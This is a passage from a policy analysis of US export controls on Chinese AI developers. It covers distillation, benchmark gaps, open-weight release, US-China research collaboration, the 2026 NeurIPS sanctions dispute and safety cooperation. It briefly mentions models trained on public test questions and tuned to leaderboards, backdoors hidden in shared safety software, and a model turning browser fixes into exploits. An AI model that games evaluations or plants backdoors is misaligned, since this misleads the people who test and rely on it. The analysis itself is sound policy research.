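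The Chinese government doesn't deny that distillation happens. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of it, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the claims as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). But the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the US used it as a pretext (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The commerce ministry had already said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

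The delay to GLM-5.5 somewhat supports the American view. If safeguards at two companies can delay a model with 3 trillion parameters, its developer must have relied quite heavily on output from those companies' models. But Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*), which suggests that the safeguards have limits. Developers can distill from any good model that remains easy to query, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't prevent distillation by themselves.

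Putting a firm on the Entity List does little to prevent distillation either. Z.AI is on the list, and Anthropic still named it in connection with distillation. Prevention depends on whether American AI companies can recognise who is querying their models.

### The measured gaps

The usual way to measure how far Chinese developers are behind is to take their best open-weight model and find the first closed model that scored as well:

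gap = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with the same score

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this sort of comparison to scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in an earlier estimate. But in October 2026 it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

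How far open-weight models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret ones are probably the better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar work.

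| Measure | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis scores, December 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

These gaps are mostly measured on the day a model comes out. If a developer is three months behind at each release and releases every six months, it is nine months behind just before the next release, and six on average. Doubling the interval to twelve months raises the average to nine, even if each new model is as close to the leaders as before. Users notice this less when several developers release at different times, because DeepSeek may release a model while Moonshot is still training one. A restriction that slows all of them at once removes that benefit.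 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

### Why a gap does not show what the controls did

These figures don't show whether export controls have worked, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. The controls could account for all three months, if Chinese developers would otherwise have drawn level by now, or for none of it, if they would have been three months behind anyway. Critics argue that the controls must have failed because China is only three months behind, and supporters can answer that they must have worked because China is still behind.

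The gap in months also depends on how fast the leaders improve. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to eight points on its index, or two points a month. If American developers doubled their pace and Chinese developers stayed eight points behind, the gap would fall to two months, although Chinese developers would be no closer in capability.

Past estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones can't reliably show the effect of a chip ban, because they vary too much with the choice of tests and models. Using Artificial Analysis scores, *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds the narrowest gap around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model built on V3, so it did far better on the tests that reasoning helps with. DeepSeek's supply of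 chips can hardly have changed much in the month between the two releases.

Amazon faces no chip restrictions, yet its best open-weight model is further behind than Moonshot's, which complicates the argument for both sides. A company can be months behind simply because it started late or spent its money elsewhere. Controls may also do damage that benchmarks don't measure. For instance, a test of K3's ability would not show that Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers.

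The new rule offers a better test because it should affect some developers more than others. Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers, while DeepSeek has been moving to Huawei's chips. If the time between Moonshot's releases grows in 2027 and DeepSeek's does not, the rule is the most likely reason. The result would be suggestive at best, because there are only a handful of developers and safeguards against distillation are tightening in the same months.

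### Did the controls encourage open-weight release?

Many of China's best models are open-weight, which may be a reaction to American pressure. In a careful version of this argument, Jin and colleagues say that models a developer can run and modify on its own machines become more valuable when it may lose access to foreign chips and services.

One study takes its main evidence from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It counts how often users copied ("forked") projects related to language models in the weeks around four American policy decisions between 2022 and 2024. On average, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among users classified as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classified as American.

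The classification is very rough. Jin and colleagues infer location from the time of day, counting any copy made up to hour 17 as Chinese and any later copy as American, which assigns 18 of the 24 hours to China. If the hours are in Universal Time, as GitHub's records normally are, the hours counted as Chinese include the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast. If copying rose equally at every hour, the measured Chinese increase would be three times the American one. The reported Chinese increase is about twelve times the American one, so the uneven split of hours doesn't explain all of it, but copies made by Europeans and Indians may explain a good part of the rest.

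Timing is another difficulty. One of the four decisions came on 2 December 2024, and in the five weeks after it DeepSeek released V3, which would have attracted programmers regardless of what Washington did. More fundamentally, it is users who copy a project, so the copying doesn't show why Alibaba or Moonshot chose to publish a model.

Official encouragement of open source is also older than the chip controls. Jin and colleagues trace it to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 made it part of national digital policy. (Huawei's listing in 2019 may have influenced the later plan, because it cost the company access to parts of Google's Android system.)

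Ordinary commercial motives explain much of why Chinese firms release open models. A latecomer with no reputation abroad can win users by giving its model away, and foreign companies that wouldn't send their data to a Chinese server may run a Chinese model on their own. Alibaba can publish a model and then rent out the machines to run it. Price competition is another incentive, and Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes Chinese developers as competing aggressively on price even as their models grow. Meta, which had no shortage of chips, also published its Llama models. Alibaba, which did face the controls, released more than 100 Qwen 2.5 models in 2024 but kept the most capable one, Qwen2.5-Max, to itself, which looks more like a sales strategy than a response to containment.

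A chip shortage gives developers one more reason to release their models openly, because other companies can then serve the users they can't. The November rule strengthens this reason because it counts only computing power provided to or for companies from China and the other embargoed countries. An American cloud company that downloads K3 and runs it for American customers is not obviously providing anything to Moonshot, so the model can run on thousands of chips that Moonshot is not allowed to rent. However, the cloud company may keep most of the revenue. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, which seems right. If computing power becomes scarcer and each model more expensive to train, some Chinese developers may decide they can no longer afford to give their best models away.

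The controls have probably reinforced a choice that most of these companies would have made anyway. Evidence about firms' decisions would be more convincing than data on programmers' habits. Researchers could check, for instance, whether the developers with the fewest chips published their weights first.

### Adoption outside China

Chinese models have spread widely, including in the United States, which restricts their makers. AP (2026) reported in July that cheap, capable open models from China were gaining American users. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers mention Qwen and DeepSeek in their papers at broadly similar rates. Programmers in the two countries also took up new open models about equally fast at first, though American interest levelled off sooner. The finding about programmers deserves less weight because it depends on the same time-of-day classification.

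Patents show a different pattern. American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues think that company lawyers prefer not to mention Chinese models, so the patents understate their use. This is plausible, but publication delays could also explain the gap. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so an invention that used DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 would not appear before the second half of 2026. ChatGPT was released more than two years before R1, so applications that mention it have had longer to be published.

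Publishing a model also lets other people improve it. Jin and colleagues examined 1,981 American and Chinese models on a public leaderboard, made up of 189 official releases and 1,792 versions modified by users. The best modified versions often matched or beat the originals, most clearly among small models. Some of that advantage comes from training for the test or from luck, since the best of nine or ten versions will usually beat a single original. Still, users can keep improving a small model after its release without its developer using any more computing power.

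### Secrecy about hardware

Chinese companies are open about their models, but Chinese owners of AI supercomputers may have become more secretive about their hardware. Pilz and colleagues, who collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers, raise this possibility but judge that it has not affected how much of the Chinese total their data cover. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their data and China 15 per cent.

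Those shares are a limited guide to who has access to computing power. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and they record where a machine is located rather than who uses it. A Chinese developer, for example, may be renting a machine in Malaysia.

A company has good reasons not to name the chips it uses. Doing so might expose a supplier that broke the rules, or show BIS which gap in the rules to close next. DeepSeek named the chips it used for V3, but the US government had already banned them by then, so the disclosure revealed little about future purchases.

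The November rule could make part of this picture clearer, because overseas data centres that serve companies from China and the other embargoed countries now have to identify their end users. But it could also leave American officials knowing less if Chinese developers move their training to machines at home, because officials could no longer ask a data centre operator in Malaysia, for example, about that work.

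### Delay at the frontier and spread below it

Two dates matter to anyone worried about dangerous capabilities: when a Chinese developer first builds a model with a given ability, and when that ability becomes cheap and available to anyone, including people with no connection to China. Controls on computing power can postpone both dates for abilities that don't exist yet, but they can't affect models that people have already downloaded.

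Older models can do harm too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which Z.AI's GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. At the time, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and Z.AI had been on the Entity List for more than a year and a half.

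Running AI models is also getting cheaper. Jin and colleagues cite the Stanford AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Interconnects AI similarly describes a market in which people pay for the best closed model because it can do new things, and open models make a task very cheap once they can do it. Restrictions on Chinese developers slow that fall in price only if nobody else publishes comparable models.

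American companies currently release open-weight models too. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo is about six months behind. If every Chinese open-weight model disappeared, the best model anyone could download would therefore be only about three months less advanced. That gap might grow, because American companies release open models partly to compete with Chinese ones and might stop without that competition. But as long as they continue, even fully effective restrictions on Chinese AI firms would delay the open release of a given capability by months rather than years.

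## Joint research and scientific conferences

American export controls don't stop a professor in California from writing a public paper with an engineer at a Chinese firm on the Entity List, but joint work between the two countries has suffered since about 2019. The best studies attribute this to American investigations of scientists, and there is much less evidence on the Entity List's effect. In 2026 a mistake about sanctions law at NeurIPS, the largest of the main AI conferences, set off a Chinese boycott that continued after the organisers apologised.

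### What the law permits

The Entity List restricts only goods, software and technology covered by the US export regulations, which don't cover published research. The eCFR's current *§ 734.7 Published* excludes from them technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, for example through a library or an open subscription.

Research intended for publication also needs no licence, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, because it counts as "fundamental research" whether or not a journal accepts it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) exempts sending a manuscript to foreign co-authors, to reviewers and to the organisers of open conferences.

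The exemption covers the results of research but not all of its inputs. A note in BIS's rule on fundamental research excludes controlled technology supplied to make the research possible. The Californian professor can therefore send a draft to a colleague at Z.AI, but would need a licence to ship an advanced chip for the experiments. Projects whose results the partners intend to keep secret aren't exempt either, which matters in AI because companies keep so many of their training methods secret.

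The Treasury's SDN list is far stricter, since Americans may not deal with anyone on it. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* interprets this as a ban on reviewing, editing or publishing a listed party's papers, because these are "services". The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) notes that in 2004 the Treasury's sanctions office reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. But that decision concerned countries, not parties on the SDN list, so it doesn't settle what a conference may do for a listed party.

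### Seven universities on the Entity List

The most direct evidence on how the US Entity List affects joint research comes from seven Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry, often called the Seven Sons of National Defence. All seven were on the list by the end of 2020. Lu and Xiao collected more than 350,000 co-written papers from these universities for *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*. Papers with American institutions increased steadily from 2007 to 2019 and then fell sharply. Papers with other Chinese institutions and with partners in countries such as France and Russia kept increasing until 2023.

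This makes the pandemic an unlikely explanation, because the pandemic would presumably have reduced work with France as well. But this doesn't show that the Entity List was responsible. The decline began straight after 2019, before BIS had finished listing the seven, and Lu and Xiao mention that the United States was also refusing visas to growing numbers of students and staff from the seven. Visa refusals could reduce joint research even where export rules allow it, because doctoral students who can't spend a year in an American laboratory are less likely to write papers with the people there.

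Lu and Xiao call their findings preliminary and say they haven't yet estimated a causal effect. Their count of 203,112 papers that the seven universities led with American partners also looks wrong, because it would be about four-fifths of all the co-written papers these universities led. It probably includes many papers with no American author. The downward trend may well be real, but the study doesn't provide a reliable estimate of its size.

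A difference-in-differences comparison with similar Chinese universities that BIS has not listed would be a better test.

### China's collaboration with the rest of the world

Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, doubts that security policies have driven researchers out of sensitive fields at all. China's output of scientific papers rose from 604,000 in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, and papers with only Chinese institutions rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million. The share with a foreign co-author therefore fell:

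2018: (604,000 − 464,000) ÷ 604,000 = 23 per cent

2025: (1,310,000 − 1,080,000) ÷ 1,310,000 = 18 per cent

The number of international papers by Chinese scientists nevertheless rose from 140,000 to 230,000. Their share fell because Chinese scientists' work with each other grew even faster.

Wagner also found that the share fell least in fields with obvious military uses. It dropped by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and materials science, compared with 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing and dentistry. She concludes that researchers kept the partnerships that mattered most to them despite the extra trouble.

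That may be right, but percentage points are a poor way to compare fields that started at different levels. If one field falls from 60 per cent to 45 and another from 20 to 15, both have lost a quarter of their share, but the first drop is three times as large in percentage points. Wagner's figures also combine all foreign partners, so they don't change when a Chinese computer scientist replaces an American co-author with a German one.

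There are signs of that replacement. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* finds that joint American and Chinese research in critical technologies peaked in 2019, though the United States remains China's largest research partner. The Wire China reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found the same peak for AI. The drop in American co-inventors on listed firms' patents is consistent with these findings.

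Researchers may be changing their language as well as their partners. Wagner compared samples of several thousand computer science papers and found that security-related words became less common after 2018 in papers with Chinese authors but more common worldwide. If this preliminary result holds up, studies that search for keywords to find sensitive research will increasingly miss ongoing joint work.

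### Investigations of scientists

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage. Few of its cases involved espionage charges, and many concerned researchers who had taken American public money without disclosing Chinese jobs or income. The department ended the programme in early 2022. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began its own investigations in 2018.

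These measures targeted people, whereas the Entity List restricts what institutions can receive. The effects of the measures are easier to study because economists can identify the scientists most exposed to them. Two teams have studied these effects using difference-in-differences, one for scientists in China and the other for scientists in the United States. In the table, the citation figure for scientists in the United States is converted from a logarithm.

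| | Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?* | Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 23,662 scientists in China who relied heavily on American co-authors | 35,140 life scientists in the US who had written with colleagues in China |
| Comparison group | 17,858 scientists in China who relied heavily on European co-authors | 78,086 life scientists in the US who had written only with colleagues in other foreign countries |
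| Years | 2013–2021 | 2015–2021 |
| Papers | About −1% | −2.1% |
| Citations | −6% | −9.6% |
| Papers in the top 5% of journals | −9% | Not comparable |

Exposed scientists in both countries wrote nearly as many papers as before, but other researchers cited those papers less, so most of the damage would not have shown up in a count of publications.

Aghion and colleagues partly explain why. The Chinese scientists replaced their lost American co-authors with people from elsewhere, so they were as likely as before to have a new co-author, but the replacements had weaker publication records. The scientists also kept working with long-standing American co-authors. Their chance of publishing with a new or recent American co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points, from 24.5 per cent, while their chance of publishing with an American co-author of more than five years rose by 1.5 points.

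The scientists who had been most cited lost the most. Those in the top third by earlier citations lost 15.9 citations a year out of 118, or 13 per cent, while those in the middle third lost 3.3 out of 52, or 6 per cent. Scientists in fields that Americans dominate also did worse, presumably because they had fewer good alternatives.

(The abstract of an earlier draft, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?*, gave the average fall in citations as 13 per cent. The body of the same draft gave 6, and the 2025 version uses 6 throughout.)

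Losing an American co-author seems to reduce a scientist's output by more than the American's share of the work. If one of four authors on a paper is American, that share is a quarter of a paper. Aghion and colleagues added up such shares for top journals and found a loss of 0.004 papers a year for each scientist, while the scientists' total output in those journals fell by 0.016, four times as much. In the four-author example, this would mean losing the whole paper. But the larger number would also include the effects of anything else that happened to scientists with American ties, such as cancelled visits, so the ratio may overstate the effect of losing one co-author.

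They extend this to the whole country and estimate that China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. This estimate is much more speculative than the rest of the study. The loss they measured is 23,662 × 0.016, or about 380 papers a year. The rest of the 12,000-paper gap depends on assuming that the same fourfold ratio applies to everyone else and that American policy caused the whole drop in joint papers. They also mention a study by Li and Wang with a similar design and a considerably smaller effect.

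### Fear among people nobody investigated

By July 2021 the NIH had disclosed cases involving 214 scientists. Even if all of them were in Jia and colleagues' exposed group of 35,140, they would make up only 0.6 per cent of it. If all 214 had stopped publishing, that could hardly explain the group's 10 per cent fall in citations. Nearly all of the loss must have come from scientists whom the NIH had not publicly accused of anything.

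Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists. Some had lost funding, and some could no longer recruit students from China. Several said they had become less willing to start projects with people in China and had moved to other topics, which slowed them down. A 2021 survey that Aghion and colleagues cite similarly found that 16 per cent of American scientists who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early. The most common reason was that they wanted to keep their distance because of the China Initiative.

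Jia and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt that the pandemic explains the decline, although Chinese laboratories did close for long periods. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and it was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. Scientists of Asian descent were also affected more, which fits a fear of investigation better than it fits closed laboratories.

These numbers don't measure the effect of sanctioning firms, because Aghion and colleagues defined the exposed group by scientists' co-authors, not their employers, and most Chinese scientists don't work at a listed institution. Some listings in 2018 to 2021 may have added to the effect. But investigations frighten people, while a listing carries no threat of prosecution for an American who writes a public paper. A mass listing would therefore probably do less harm to joint research than investigations, unless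 universities treated it as a sign that investigations would follow.

### The boycott after the First World War

The studies of the China Initiative end in 2021, too early to show the effects of a long separation. Aghion and colleagues relate their work to a historical study by the economists Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) of the First World War and the years after it, when Allied scientists shut Germans and Austrians out of international conferences and associations. Scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad then published less in top journals, and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, than those who had relied on research from home.

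The comparison with AI is loose. During the war, foreign journals arrived late or not at all, so scientists lost access to results as well as contact with the people who produced them. A Chinese engineer today can read an American preprint within minutes of its release, and Chinese developers have readily adopted American methods. Aghion and colleagues also cite a study by Flynn and co-authors in which Chinese scientists who cited American work did about as well after 2018 as those who cited British work. Separation today probably harms researchers less than it did in 1920, as long as laboratories keep publishing. They mainly lose the benefits of personal contact, such as criticism, training and knowledge of which experiments failed.

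### Four days in March 2026

Many of those people meet at NeurIPS. The Wire China cites an analysis in which China overtook the United States in papers presented there in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* cites WIRED's count, in which American and Chinese laboratories collaborated on only 141 papers in 2025, or 2.7 per cent, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before, or 3.0 per cent.

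On 23 March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS published the handbook for that year's conference, which said the foundation could not provide services such as peer review to sanctioned organisations. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), this was the first time NeurIPS had explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions. The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers far more than the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. The tool also includes companies such as Megvii and CloudWalk, which are on the Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list. That list restricts investment in the companies but does not prohibit reviewing their papers.

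| Status of a Chinese institution | Can Americans write a public paper with it? | NeurIPS under the 23 March link | NeurIPS after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Entity List only | Yes | Not in the Treasury tool | Allowed |
| On the Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list | Yes | Barred | Allowed |
| On the SDN list | Generally no | Barred | Barred |

On 25 March the China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, responded by calling on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to the conference or review for it. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports that the Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal.

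A day later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, condemned the policy as "political hegemony", as Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026) reports that CAST stopped paying for Chinese scholars to travel to NeurIPS and promised the money to other conferences. CAST also said it would no longer count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when deciding on research funding.

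Researchers outside China also protested. At least six scholars publicly turned down invitations to serve as area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee decisions on papers. The Transmitter quotes Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who had no connection to any sanctioned institution but refused to review because the policy "unfairly harms researchers".

On 27 March the organisers reversed the policy. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The corrected rule bars only parties on the SDN list and people affiliated with them. NeurIPS said the rule was consistent with its own past practice and with that of ACM and IEEE, the two big professional bodies in computing and engineering.

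Some confusion remained after the correction. The corrected page wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department. Tang's article had described the original rule as covering the SDN list, with about 873 Chinese entries. Few of those entities are likely to be writing machine learning papers. The corrected rule covers roughly the same list, so a Chinese reader of the press that week could easily have concluded that nothing had changed.

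Lawyers or conference staff can easily make such a mistake. Like an exporter who refuses lawful sales, a conference gains little from publishing a paper by Megvii and risks a heavy penalty if it publishes one for an SDN. The Wire China found similar caution at American universities, where a computer science professor whose work is all public said that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Ren Mengye of New York University said people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

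### After the apology

CAST had withdrawn credit for NeurIPS papers in response to the American rule, but it did not restore credit after the apology and the end of the rule. Chinese researchers still had to decide by the May deadline where to submit their work.

Suppose a Chinese researcher values a NeurIPS paper at 100 and the same paper at another conference at 60. If there is a probability p that the NeurIPS paper will count for nothing at home, it is worth submitting there only if

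100 × (1 − p) > 60

so p must be below 40 per cent. The apology removed the danger that NeurIPS would reject the paper unread. It did nothing about p. A former area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit, for fear that it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. National scientific bodies, he said, had also begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to become more competitive. If those conferences improve as a result, that effect could last long after everyone has forgotten the handbook.

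PulseAugur's *China leads AI conference paper submissions amid US tensions* points out that mainland China and Hong Kong produced more than half of the papers accepted that spring at ICLR, another leading AI conference. Authors had submitted those papers months before the NeurIPS handbook appeared, so the figure can't show how they reacted to it. Some early reports, including this one, still suggested that the dispute had done little harm.

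NeurIPS opened in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. Sokolov and Kogan (2026) report in *NeurIPS 2026* that the main track had 7,896 papers and that about 35,000 people attended the conference. Nobody seems to have published a count by country yet.

The total rules out a complete boycott. If Chinese institutions produced a third of the 5,290 papers in 2025, everyone else produced about 3,500 and would have had to more than double their output in a year to reach 7,896 without any Chinese papers. At the end of November, the organising committee still included people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. But the conference's overall growth could easily hide a moderate fall in Chinese submissions. A better measure is China's share of accepted papers compared with 2025, ideally alongside its share at ICLR in 2027, which CAST has not penalised.

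### What broader restrictions would change

If BIS put most of China's AI developers on the Entity List, their researchers could still write public papers with Americans and present them at NeurIPS. The legal position would be very different if the Treasury put them on the SDN list. NeurIPS would then have to turn away anyone affiliated with them, and one such author is presumably enough to exclude a paper. If a share q of all authors had a tie to a listed firm and each paper had n authors, drawn at random, the share of papers affected would be

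1 − (1 − q)^n

If 5 per cent of authors work at sanctioned firms and each paper has six authors, 26 per cent of papers would have at least one author from a sanctioned firm, assuming authors are distributed at random. The real figure would be lower because colleagues at the same firm tend to write together, but sanctions would still affect many university papers through a single co-author.

Americans would lose more from such a split than they would have a decade ago. Bloomberg's *China Closing In on US as Leader in Global Science, Study Shows* (2025) reports that scientists based in China held 45 per cent of the leading roles in joint projects with Americans in 2023, up from 30 per cent in 2010, according to an analysis of almost 6 million papers. The director of ACM told The Wire China that 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles ACM published in 2025 had a corresponding author in China, double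 the figure for 2020.

A mass addition to the Entity List would do much less damage if universities and conferences understood it correctly, but the NeurIPS episode is a reason to doubt that they would. BIS and the Treasury could reduce the risk with little effort by publishing a joint notice with each large batch of listings, stating which ones affect co-authorship, peer review and conference attendance. Yasser Roudi of King's College London suggested to The Transmitter that conferences tell researchers whether they have asked the Treasury for exemptions. Clear guidance in March would probably have prevented NeurIPS's incorrect link, but once CAST had responded, no American agency could restore the credit that Chinese researchers had lost.

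## AI safety cooperation

US restrictions on Chinese AI firms leave most public safety work legal. They mainly block private exchanges, such as sending a firm on the Entity List an unpublished test or the technical details of a newly found danger. Adding many Chinese AI firms to the list would therefore have little effect on published research or voluntary commitments, but it would make it much harder for American and Chinese developers to test each other's models before release. The two governments can still talk, and in 2026 they agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel, even as Washington tightened its controls.

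### What each restriction would block

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. In coordination, each side pursues a common goal separately, as when governments sign the same statement. In collaboration, they work together, as when the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an OpenAI model. Export controls mostly disrupt collaboration, because partners usually have to send each other software, data or technical advice.

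| Activity | Entity List | SDN list | Headquarters-based compute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public papers | Legal, though some researchers avoid them | Generally blocked | No direct effect |
| Shared benchmarks | Published tests legal; unpublished ones probably need a licence | Joint work blocked | No direct effect |
| Joint tests of unreleased models | Often need a licence | Blocked | Legal below the chip threshold |
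| Exchange of dangerous-capability findings | Legal if published; private technical details may need a licence | Blocked between firms | No direct effect |
| Incident reporting | Legal to receive a report; a technical reply may need a licence | Blocked between firms; governments can still talk | No direct effect |
| Common commitments | Legal | Separate promises possible; a joint organisation generally not | No direct effect |

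Several of these entries are inferences from the general rules, and a cautious company lawyer might read the rules more strictly. The Federal Register notice that listed Z.AI sets a presumption that licence applications will be denied. An American tester who has written secret software to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons would therefore probably not get the licence needed to send it to Z.AI. If the tester publishes the software instead, Z.AI can use it freely, but any developer can then train on the questions, which makes the scores less reliable.

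The Entity List restricts only what goes to the listed firm, so it affects incident reporting in one direction. Z.AI could lawfully warn an American company that criminals had found a way round both companies' safeguards, but the American company might need a licence to send back the unpublished code that fixes the problem. Z.AI would have less reason to report the next incident if it got nothing useful in return.

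The headquarters-based compute rule is a much smaller obstacle to testing than to training. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 3,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 38 could hold the model, and ten copies would need 380 chips, about half the rule's threshold of 757. However, a data centre that already supplies Chinese companies with computing power close to the threshold would have little capacity left under the rule for safety tests.

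American companies also refuse access for their own reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown weaknesses in software, and gave selected organisations the model to help them protect their systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict all foreign access to Mythos and its safeguarded version, Fable, though it later lifted the order for Fable. Removing all Chinese developers from the Entity List would not have given any of them access to the programme.

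### Areas that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues focus mainly on what a country risks by cooperating. They identify four dangers: joint safety work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then rate four areas of research against these dangers.

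| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

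Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They score well because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification means checking a claim, for instance that a company used no more than a stated amount of computing power to train a model. The partners can agree in advance what to reveal, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution.

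Evaluations are more sensitive because a tester tries to get the most out of a model, and the methods for doing that may also be useful to its developer. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to improve its answers and is now also a valuable testing technique. Shared infrastructure, such as a cluster of chips for safety experiments, is the most sensitive because a partner could use it for something else.

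These ratings are the judgement of Bucknall and colleagues, who give no numbers and say they did not compare the benefits of the areas. This is a serious limitation, because a ranking by risk alone favours work that is low-risk only because it achieves little, such as a joint glossary. Testing whether a model could help terrorists build a weapon carries more risk, but it could easily be worth more to both countries than another set of principles.

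American law fits this ranking fairly well, except on verification. The Entity List hardly affects work on protocols, which depends on public knowledge, and it restricts the private exchanges that evaluations often need. But it could also hinder verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider comparatively safe. Some proposed methods would build the checks into AI chips, so the partners might have to explain how their chips work. If that information were controlled, an American company would need a licence to share it with a listed firm.

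Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find backdoors. Open development would also solve much of the legal problem, since published technology generally falls outside the export rules. Verification is probably the best area to try first, because without some way to check compliance, neither government has much reason to believe the other's promises about AI.

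The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology they protect. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both safer and more useful.

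### Who writes safety papers together

China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and remained so in the later years that Bucknall and colleagues examined. Even so, Americans wrote a large majority of their safety papers without a foreign co-author.

The data exclude 2023 and 2024, which were incomplete, so they end about when the October 2022 chip controls began and well before BIS listed Z.AI. They count a paper once for each foreign country involved, so a paper by American, Chinese and British authors counts for both China and Britain. Nobody seems to have published a newer count of safety papers. Joint AI papers of all kinds peaked in 2019, and China could remain America's biggest partner in safety research even as the number of joint papers fell.

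Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the United States and China. He was talking about AI research in general, and one professor's impression is weaker evidence than a count. A useful study would track the share of American safety papers with a Chinese co-author up to 2026 and separate co-authors at listed institutions from the rest.

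### Safety partners on the Entity List

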